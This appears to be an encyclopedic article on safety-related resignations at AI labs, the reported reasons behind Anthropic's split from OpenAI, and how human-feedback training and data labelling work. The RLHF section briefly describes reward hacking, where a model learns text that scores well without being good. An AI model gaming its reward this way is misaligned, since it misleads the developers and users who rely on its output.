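# Safety-Driven Departures from AI Labs and Disputes over Human Feedback Labour

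## AI labs, safety teams and human feedback work

A small number of companies build the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To make those models safe enough to sell, the companies need two groups of workers. They employ researchers to study how a model might do harm and to design training that prevents it. They also pay data workers, most of them through other firms, to write, rank and label the text for that training.

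Safety researchers and data workers have both been in public dispute with AI companies since 2020. Researchers have resigned, saying that speed and revenue were taking priority over safety, and one group of them founded a rival company, Anthropic. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Over the same years, reporters, scholars and courts have examined data workers' pay and the material they have to read.

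*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team, whose job was to make models do what their developers and users intend, hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. According to a note on the first page, two coauthors had changed employers, with Amanda Askell moving to Anthropic and Paul Christiano to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned from OpenAI in 2024.

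### The main labs

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that builds large general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and reported $1 billion in pledges, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. It said it was a nonprofit because nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and when it did, a leading institution should be able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

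In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, took 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them, although at the changeover all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, put the company's value at $852 billion in June 2026. A month earlier, a judge had dismissed Musk's lawsuit to undo the conversion.

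Seven former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, which makes Claude. Huamani reports that the company was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of stock market trading in November 2026. Anthropic too is a public benefit corporation, a legal status under which companies pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. However, Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that experts think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come only when the public benefit becomes costly. The legal status is therefore weak evidence of how much a lab would give up for safety.

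Google created its Google DeepMind division, which makes the Gemini models, in 2023 by merging two research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. Musk started his own lab, xAI, the same year. It merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026).

### Two senses of safety

People who work on AI use "safety" for two worries. One is present harm, such as a chatbot producing hateful text, a hiring system disadvantaging women, or the exploitation of workers who help produce AI systems. The other is loss of control, the fear that a future system more capable than its overseers will pursue goals nobody intended, with catastrophic results. Researchers who study present harms mostly call their field AI ethics, while those who study loss of control mostly call theirs AI safety.

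AI safety and AI ethics researchers differ over what goes wrong. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety side to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and to a later list of technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In this view, a failure usually starts with a badly specified objective, and the remedy is better engineering. Ethics researchers start from the society around the system. They ask whose interests the objective serves, and look for remedies in regulation and in giving affected people a say in design.

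Much of the ill feeling between AI ethics and safety researchers comes from an argument about resources. Ethics researchers object that speculative catastrophes draw talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Safety researchers complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to know what to change. The ethics researchers' objection depends on how much the two communities compete for the same resources. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* points out that they draw on different sources of funding, which weakens the objection about money but not the one about public attention. The objection has more force inside a single company, where one budget funds both kinds of work.

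Researchers also disagree about what "safety" should cover. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against reserving the term for future catastrophes, because that would exclude experts on present harms from political deliberation and let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) is more cautious about merging the research communities. It recommends that they work together on shared problems, but allows that they may do better research if each keeps its own outlook.

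Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between the camps by mapping co-authorship in 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the camps. The gap in subject matter is probably narrower than the gap in collaboration. The study sorted papers largely by keyword, and 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both lists. It also left out preprints, where labs publish much of their work.

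The episodes since 2020 involve both senses of safety, preventing present harms and preventing loss of control. Timnit Gebru, whose exit from Google in 2020 remains in dispute, worked on ethics. OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to prepare for AI smarter than people. A lab can spend heavily on one kind of safety while neglecting the other, so a resignation over loss of control is poor evidence about how the same lab treats present harms.

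### How human feedback training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards answers that people rate as better. A language model is first trained to predict the next word, which alone makes it a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained only to predict the next word, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about an executive order, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences.

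Ouyang and colleagues established the standard method with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from users of OpenAI's test site and some that the contractors made up. The team then trained its GPT-3 model to imitate these answers.

The contractors then judged answers instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the researchers collected several answers from their models, and a contractor ranked four to nine of them. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, so a single ranking produces a lot of preference data. Lambert explains that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

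A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the rankings. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the scores give the probability that a person would prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the contractor chose A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73 per cent. Training then widens the gap a little if the contractor chose A, or narrows it by more if the contractor chose B, because the prediction was further off.

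The reward model can only be as consistent as the human judgments it is trained on. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. When tested on contractors whose judgments were not used in training, reward models predicted the preferred answer about 70 per cent of the time.

In the last step, the main model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them without further human ranking, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates human judgment, so a model can learn to produce text that scores well but isn't good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted too far from its state after the first step.

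The method worked well for improving the product. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. The safety gains were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, and it did not improve significantly on two tests of bias. RLHF moves a model towards whatever its raters reward, which can include safety if the company asks for it. The team had told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first while they produced training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

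AI labs now use automated judgments alongside human ones for this work. Lambert, in an edition of November 2026, puts the cost of one human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, against less than a cent for the same judgment from an AI model. He adds that companies still use human data and often regard it as a competitive advantage. It is unknown how much the leading labs still use. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the published documentation of six model families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, and found limited detail on how companies select and train their raters. The documentation for recent releases disclosed the least about human feedback.

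### Labelling toxic text

A toxicity classifier is a model, separate from the chatbot, that detects violent, hateful or sexual text. Workers help train it by reading passages one at a time and labelling each with the categories that apply, rather than choosing the better of several answers. The classifier learns from many such labels to estimate how likely a new passage is to belong to a category. A company can then use it to remove such text from training data or to block a chatbot's answer before a user sees it.

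In public debate, RLHF often also refers to work such as the labelling of toxic text that OpenAI bought from the outsourcing firm Sama in Kenya. In the InstructGPT project, by contrast, OpenAI used contractors' rankings to train the model and an existing classifier, Perspective, to help measure how toxic the finished model's answers were.

For workers, the main difference is what they read. Training a classifier takes many examples of what it has to detect, so its labellers read large amounts of abusive material. InstructGPT's contractors mostly read answers to everyday requests. They also had boxes to tick for sexual and violent content, but Ouyang and colleagues found such content too rare in customers' prompts to compare models meaningfully. The two kinds of work overlap somewhat, because InstructGPT's contractors also received answers to 1,729 prompts from a toxicity test set.

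### From lab to worker

Labs seldom employ data workers directly. A lab writes the instructions and pays an outsourcing firm, or vendor, to recruit and manage the workers, sometimes through further intermediaries. OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which sells labelled data.

Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *Where does AI come from?*, studied the supply chains for AI data work in France, Madagascar and Venezuela, with comparison countries for each, through more than 3,600 questionnaires and several hundred interviews. The chains ranged from online marketplaces, where clients buy small tasks from people who count as independent businesses, to firms with offices, managers and employment contracts. Marketplaces suit large volumes and sudden peaks in demand, while clients with confidential data prefer a firm they can supervise.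 Language influences where the work goes abroad. French technology companies look for workers in Madagascar, a former colony where about a quarter of the population speaks French.

Tubaro and colleagues argue that in either arrangement the client sets the standards and priorities but avoids responsibility for wages and supervision. Their fieldwork, from 2018 to 2022, covered technology companies in general, so it describes the usual structure rather than any particular lab's contract terms. Some labs work more directly with contractors than others. InstructGPT's researchers, for example, trained their contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

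Lambert describes the same chain from the buyer's side. A typical contract for preference data might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and a contract of about $500,000 counts as small. Buyers discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of poor quality, and some data worth millions of dollars probably never reaches a finished model. These sums are what the lab pays the vendor, and workers' wages cannot be inferred from them.

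### Timeline of the main episodes

| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit |
| 2019 | OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary |
| December 2020 | Timnit Gebru leaves Google |
| February 2021 | Google dismisses Margaret Mitchell |
| 2021 | Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic |
| Late 2021 | OpenAI signs contracts with Sama |
| May 2022 | Former content moderator Daniel Motaung sues Meta and Sama in Kenya |
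| January 2023 | *TIME* reports on Sama's work for OpenAI |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton announces his departure from Google |
| July 2023 | OpenAI announces the Superalignment team |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board removes Altman, who returns within days |
| April 2024 | News outlets report that OpenAI has dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner |
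| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave OpenAI, which dissolves the Superalignment team |
| May 2024 | *Vox* reports on OpenAI's exit agreements |
| June 2024 | Current and former lab employees publish an open letter on the right to warn |
| December 2024 | A former data worker sues Scale AI over pay in California |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's for-profit arm becomes a public benefit corporation |
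| May 2026 | A judge dismisses Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

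## The founding of Anthropic in private notes, memos and interviews

Much of the detail about why Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in December 2020 became public only in 2026, in three long articles. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April article in the *New Yorker* drew on more than 200 pages of documents related to Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's safety team. The documents include notes that Amodei kept for years under the heading "My Experience with OpenAI". Keach Hagey and Berber Jin's March article in the *Wall Street Journal*, which To Vima republished, relied on current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, most of them unnamed. Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a September article in the *Atlantic*, which 龙 summarises in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

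The evidence in these accounts varies in reliability. An email shows what its author wrote on a given date. Amodei's notes give one side of his conversations, and he wrote some of the notes well after the events. The unnamed sources are harder still to assess, since many probably own shares in one of two competing companies. Farrow and Marantz found a long accumulation of alleged deceptions in the notes, but no single damning document.

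### Staff cuts and a plan to sell AI to governments

Amodei, a biophysicist by training, moved from Google to OpenAI in 2016. He shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and Holden Karnofsky, the founder of a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, a movement that took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Hagey and Jin describe an argument there that year with Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders. Brockman thought AI's makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming, while Amodei and Karnofsky preferred to tell the government first. Brockman later saw the disagreement as a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Both sides wanted to handle a powerful technology responsibly and disagreed about how to do it.

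Staff cuts in 2017 did the first serious damage. Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, for a spreadsheet listing each employee's contributions. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, including one future founder of Anthropic. Amodei thought the firings needlessly cruel, according to Hagey and Jin's unnamed sources, who also supplied the rest of this account. The firings had nothing to do with the dangers of AI, but they help to explain why he did not want Brockman or Sutskever in charge.

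That autumn, an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired proposed in a presentation to OpenAI's leaders that the lab could coordinate AI companies and eventually connect them with the US government, as a step towards international control of advanced AI. According to Hagey and Jin, the proposal gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling governments artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental tasks. When Amodei asked which governments, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei regarded a sale to Russia and China as close to treason and considered quitting.

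Five people described to Roose a more developed version of the idea, which they knew as the "Countries Plan". They said Brockman and Sutskever envisaged an auction in which the United States and other major powers would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. The two men reasoned that governments would eventually take such a technology from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it while it needed the money. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roose that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

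Roose also obtained an email that Amodei sent to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives in December 2017. Amodei wrote that the plan would intensify an arms race, could lead to human rights atrocities and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. The email is the firmest evidence from the early years, because it shows Amodei objecting in writing to a fundraising plan on grounds of safety and human rights three years before he left. It cannot establish that he described the plan fairly, which is what OpenAI denies.

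Musk left early in 2018 and Altman took over the leadership. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and that Altman promised this. Amodei then learned in a meeting that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. The account of the promise to Amodei relies on unnamed sources, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirmed the second promise to Farrow and Marantz. Brockman called it informal and said Altman had volunteered it. Altman denied trading it for the title of chief executive, which he said he took only because others asked him to.

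In an early entry in his notes, Amodei recalled asking Brockman about his priorities and hearing "money and power". Brockman disputes this. In his own diary from the time, Brockman wrote that he would be content not to get rich from OpenAI as long as nobody else did, but in another entry he asked himself what he wanted and listed whatever would bring him a billion dollars.

### The merge-and-assist clause and Microsoft's veto

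By 2018 Amodei wanted OpenAI to state what it would and would not do. He has said he began drafting a charter early that year and argued for its most radical clause in weeks of talks with Altman and Brockman. The published charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

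People at OpenAI called this the "merge and assist" clause. It addresses the danger that two labs close to building AGI will both cut safety work for fear of losing. If the trailing lab has promised to help the leader, the leader has less reason to hurry. But OpenAI could keep that promise only if it remained free to join forces with a competitor, and outside investors had strong reason to object to that.

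OpenAI negotiated a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in 2019. Amodei had helped pitch the deal to Bill Gates, but many on his safety team worried that Microsoft's terms would override OpenAI's ethical commitments. *The Information* reported in a profile of Amodei, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) translated into Chinese, that even before GPT-3's training began, the team also feared the model might reach the level of AGI. This fear delayed the investment by several months. GPT-3 turned out to be far less capable than that, so the delay is good evidence that the team was sincerely alarmed, but not that its judgment was sound.

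According to Farrow and Marantz, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to the first, the merge-and-assist clause. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and made another colleague confirm it. Altman doesn't remember the incident.

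In Roose's account, by contrast, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft would not give up a veto over a future acquisition of OpenAI. Amodei concluded that Altman had either conceded the point to close the deal quickly or never raised it, and had then lied to him. The two accounts may describe different stages of one negotiation, but they differ on whether Altman denied that the term existed or blamed Microsoft for it. This makes both weaker evidence of what Altman said than of what Amodei came to believe.

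The contract could show whether Microsoft had a veto, but not what Altman told anyone. The "eighty per cent" figure is also Amodei's own weighting. A veto on mergers would have blocked the most obvious way for OpenAI to join forces with another lab, but OpenAI could still have stopped competing and shared its research without merging.

### Fights over language models and credit

OpenAI's language models grew out of researcher Alec Radford's work. Amodei, then research director, was convinced that bigger models would be better. Roose describes a 26-page internal essay from 2017, "Big Blob of Compute", in which Amodei argued that machine intelligence depends largely on scale. Amodei's teams also helped to pioneer the human feedback training that later turned GPT-3 into a usable assistant. By the time the disputes over language models began, Amodei was both the head of safety and one of the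 main people making OpenAI's models more powerful.

Brockman wanted to work on the language project, but Dario Amodei firmly opposed this. Hagey and Jin's unnamed sources describe what followed. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied on his behalf. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. Dario Amodei then listed reasons to keep Brockman out in a staff meeting. None of the reported reasons concerned safety, and one was that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. Radford was mortified that his preferences were being used in a fight between executives. Altman and Brockman gave way.

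Amodei also complained to people that Altman underplayed his role, and he was annoyed that Brockman went on a podcast to discuss the charter, to which Amodei felt he had contributed more. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide. When Amodei asked who the slides were for, he learned that Brockman and Altman were about to meet Barack Obama, and he was angry that they had left him out. In 2019 Amodei asked to be promoted to vice president of research. Altman agreed and, in an email to the board that November, promised that Amodei would report to him directly and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Altman wrote, Amodei had agreed not to denigrate projects he did not believe in.

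A few months later Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of plotting against him. The notes and the unnamed sources broadly agree about the meeting. Altman said he had heard of the plot from another senior executive. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied saying so, and Altman then denied having made the claim. Hagey and Jin describe the supposed plot as a campaign to send the board negative feedback about Altman, while Amodei's notes describe it as a coup. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he remembered the meeting slightly differently and had accused the siblings only of "political behavior".

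In March 2020, when relations among the executives were very poor, Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman had seen the review beforehand and called it "tough but fair". Daniela Amodei rebutted it point by point, and the argument grew so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review. She may have seen what she was doing as ordinary caution about how the lab worked rather than obstruction, but outsiders cannot tell which description fits without the reviews.

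### The terms for staying and the exit

Amodei had thought of leaving for DeepMind in 2019. According to Roose, Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who led research on how models improve with size, proposed instead that they take everyone who cared about safety and start a company. By late 2020 seven founders had agreed to do it.

The reports differ on what would have kept Amodei at OpenAI. Hagey and Jin write that Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, and that Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. Roose adds that Amodei also demanded a veto for the safety team over new products. Amodei expected Altman to refuse the veto and hoped to extract concessions. The veto was a safety measure, while the other two terms would have given Amodei more independence from Altman and spared him from working with a rival. Since he demanded the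 veto partly as a bargaining position, it is uncertain whether he would have stayed if Altman had granted it.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. A "market" company expected to do good by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. He put OpenAI in this group. A "public-good" company would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI directly. Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. Hagey and Jin describe the memo without naming their source. If their account is accurate, he objected to how much weight OpenAI gave to commerce, since his ideal company would also have sold products.

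The seven prepared their exit in a private Slack channel called "BATNA", a business-school abbreviation for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". There they discussed which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they would need, according to 凤凰网's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another summary of Roose. Daniela Amodei led the talks with the lawyers, which the group called "the divorce". OpenAI let them recruit staff for a few weeks in exchange for a year without poaching, and let them take some internal research documents. Both sides agreed not to disparage each other in public.

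Amodei announced the departures at an online staff meeting in December 2020. Jack Clark, then head of policy and one of the seven, typed "I love you all" into the chat. OpenAI then cut the group off from the meeting, their email and their laptops. Other employees followed the founders, and Hagey and Jin count nearly a dozen departures besides the Amodeis.

### How the founders have explained it

OpenAI's public notice that month gave no hint of a quarrel. The company thanked Amodei, said he shared its goal of responsible AI, and said the new venture would probably do less product development and more research. If Roose is right about the non-disparagement agreement, both sides had a contractual reason to be polite, so the notice's friendly tone is weak evidence that they parted on good terms.

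The founders' early interviews were about research. Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that his group had believed models would keep improving with more computing power but also needed alignment work. He added that the group's members trusted one another. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that they had not left over the Microsoft deal or out of opposition to selling AI, noting that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said he was concerned with how a company sold AI.

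That answer is hard to reconcile with the usual short account, given by Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, that the founders left partly because OpenAI put too much emphasis on commercial products. It also fits poorly with Amodei's recollection that Microsoft's veto betrayed most of the charter. The statements are consistent if he left because he believed Altman had misled him about the deal, rather than because of the deal itself.

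More recently, Amodei has talked mostly about character. In an interview reported by The Decoder, he said that he had no technical disagreement with OpenAI's leaders but had lost faith in their sincerity. He would not work for "someone whose motivations are not sincere, who's not an honest person". In a June 2026 interview on Bloomberg's *The Circuit*, reported by Business Today (2026), he asked why anyone would argue when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a summary of the longer version of that interview, also lists distrust and dishonesty as his reasons for leaving.

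By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Hagey and Jin report that Anthropic's internal brand strategy was to present itself as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. The change of emphasis suits that strategy because it presents OpenAI's chief executive as untrustworthy. But Amodei did not invent the distrust for commercial reasons, since he expressed it throughout his private notes, which he marked "Do Not Share" and in which he wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Altman attributes such criticism to his tendency, especially early in his career, to avoid conflict.

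### Safety, distrust and power

The split can be read as a dispute about safety, a loss of trust in Altman and Brockman, or a struggle over power and credit, and there is evidence for each reading. The 2017 email and the merge-and-assist clause concern the risks of AI and are among the best-documented parts of the story. The case for distrust is broader but relies more on Amodei's word. Besides the Microsoft veto, for example, he claimed to have found a longer list of approved GPT-3 customers than the one Altman had given him. The argument over the language project, the Obama meeting and the promise of equal publicity concern status, and the accounts of them come mainly from unnamed sources. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* reaches much the same conclusion from Hagey and Jin's reporting, that there is plenty of evidence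 for the safety explanation but the breakup also involved slights and power struggles.

These readings are compatible because Amodei's view of the technology links them. Anyone who thinks AGI could do enormous harm will care a great deal about who controls it and whether that person tells the truth. According to *The Information*'s profile, Amodei has long feared that Altman would end up in control of the most powerful AI, which is a worry about safety, trustworthiness and power at once. Reporting directly to the board would have given Amodei more status and a way round a chief executive he considered dishonest.

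The same link made it easy to present an ordinary office fight as a matter of principle. A former colleague told Roose that Amodei would say the company had to do something because it was morally right, and that "because of safety" became a quick way to win any argument, which infuriated people on other teams. Amodei may well have believed it each time, but an outsider can't infer from his use of the word "safety" that a given dispute was about risk.

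Ambition alone is a poor explanation. It accounts for Amodei's complaints about credit but not for the departure of nearly a dozen other people, most of whom had no reported quarrel over podcasts or job titles. Some no doubt followed a leader they liked. But they all left the lab that had just built GPT-3 for a company without computers or a settled name, which is easier to understand if they also shared his doubts. In 2023, OpenAI's board read secret memos in which Sutskever also accused Altman of lying, and then removed him. The board approached Amodei about merging the companies and taking Altman's place, but Palazzolo reports in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the idea did not get very far. Amodei ran his own lab by then, so the episode reveals little about what he had wanted in 2020.

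### Whether a rival served safety

Even if the founders' motives were sincere, that would not show that founding a competitor made AI safer. To justify founding one, they argue that AI would keep advancing whether or not they took part. They also argue that the most serious safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models to study them. Finally, they argue that a careful company at the frontier can set an example that customers, governments and competitors will push other labs to follow. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top".

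Customers have rewarded some kinds of safety. Kahn reports that finance and health care clients pressed the software company Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered its models more secure. Amodei says that businesses "value trust and reliability", so safety research and sales support each other. This is evidence for the third step, but only for present harms. A bank gains from a model that does not leak its data, but it gains nothing extra when a lab delays a powerful model to lower the risk of losing control of it. The founders left OpenAI largely over risks like loss of control.

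Critics answer that the founders sped up the race, partly through their work at OpenAI. Four of the seven coauthored the January 2020 paper on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Several also worked on GPT-3. Publishing this research showed competitors where to invest. The founders reply that somebody would soon have built such models anyway. Critics counter that Google, which had invented the underlying design, did not fully commit to giant language models until ChatGPT alarmed its executives in late 2022. The criticism is serious, but it applies to work done before Anthropic existed. The founders' departure may even have slowed OpenAI briefly, since colleagues at the December meeting were asking who would now train GPT-4.

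The effect of the rivalry is easier to see in the release of Claude. *TIME* reported in 2024 that Anthropic had finished training an early version in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. By waiting, Anthropic sacrificed the lead with consumers to OpenAI, which supports the founders' claim to be more careful. But the decision delayed the public's access to the technology only slightly, because a competitor had a similar product nearly ready.

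Something similar happened with military work in 2026. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for "all lawful uses". In response, the government barred Anthropic from defence business. Altman then announced that OpenAI had agreed to do classified work for the Defense Department.

A second well-funded lab also puts pressure on the first. Deepa Seetharaman and Echo Wang of Reuters, in The Star's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), suggest that without the rivalry the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly. OpenAI employees who spoke to Roose called the Amodeis hypocrites for warning of AI's dangers while accelerating the race. These employees work for a competitor, but Anthropic's growth gives their complaint some force. In 2021 Amodei pictured a research lab of about 50 people and expected building AGI to cost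 around $10 billion. By the end of 2025 Anthropic had about 2,300 employees, and in 2026 it gave up its promise not to train a model without adequate safeguards. Kaplan's reason, as quoted by Frontier Voices, was that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

That reason weakens the founders' case more than the critics' arguments do. If a careful lab at the frontier reliably pulled others towards caution, it would have less need to match their speed. Amodei now looks to governments for the restraint that competition has not produced, and told CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* in September 2026, "We need to slow down." His call may carry more weight because he runs a leading lab, one of the benefits the founders hoped for, but in making it he also in effect admits that Anthropic's example was not enough.

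Anthropic has probably sped up the AI race, and it is harder to judge whether its safety research and political influence justify that. People have reason to be glad that Anthropic exists if they think the technical problems are manageable with skill and care, but not if they think the problems are much harder. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped to create it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes a middle position, arguing that a lab can be the best available option and still not be good enough. When the founders left OpenAI, they set themselves the standard of being better than it, which is much easier than making the arrival of AGI safe.

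## Resignation letters and public statements, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with a polite public notice and kept their complaints in private notes and memos. Since 2023, people leaving AI labs have more often given their reasons publicly, usually in a post on X or in a newspaper. They allege broken promises, a culture that gives safety too little weight, a dangerous race between companies, or harm from a particular product or contract.

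Outsiders can check some of these complaints more easily than others. They can compare a company's promise with what it did, and see whether a product carries advertising. Complaints about culture depend on the word of people who worked there. Warnings about a race are mostly forecasts, though they often include claims about what people in the labs believe, which other insiders can confirm or deny.

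| Person | Job | Left | Main reason given | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Vice president, Google | May 2023 | To speak freely about AI's dangers | Public speaking |
| William Saunders | Safety researcher, OpenAI | February 2024 | Lost faith in the company's decisions | Testified to the US Senate |
| Jan Leike | Joint head of Superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | Products took priority over safety | Anthropic |
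| Miles Brundage | Adviser on AGI readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | To publish freely | Nonprofit on AI audits |
| Steven Adler | Safety researcher, OpenAI | November 2024, announced January 2025 | The race to AGI | Independent writing |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | Pressure on values | Planned to study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig | Economist, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Fellowship at Harvard |
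| Caitlin Kalinowski | Head of robotics hardware, OpenAI | March 2026 | A rushed military contract | Planned to stay in robotics |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | September 2026 | The race to superintelligence | Considering commentary or auditing |

### Leaving to speak freely

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023 to talk openly about the technology's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he had once believed general AI was decades away but no longer did, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Some readers took the interview as an attack on Google. Hinton replied that he had left so that he could speak without having to consider the effect on the company, and that it had acted very responsibly.

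His departure suggests that even a vice president with his reputation felt he could not speak freely about AI while working for a company that sold it. It is not evidence that Google neglected safety. Google responded that it remained committed to a responsible approach.

Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for AGI, left the company in October 2024. He said he wanted more freedom to publish and to give people less reason to think him biased. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that whether they were on track to be ready in time was a separate question. OpenAI said it supported his decision, and it disbanded his team. Brundage later founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

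### Complaints about culture

Jan Leike's statement was much more hostile. He left OpenAI in May 2024, in the same week as Ilya Sutskever, his co-leader on the Superalignment team. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Outsiders can't check that directly. But Leike also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fixed share of it. In effect, he was accusing the company of breaking a promise.

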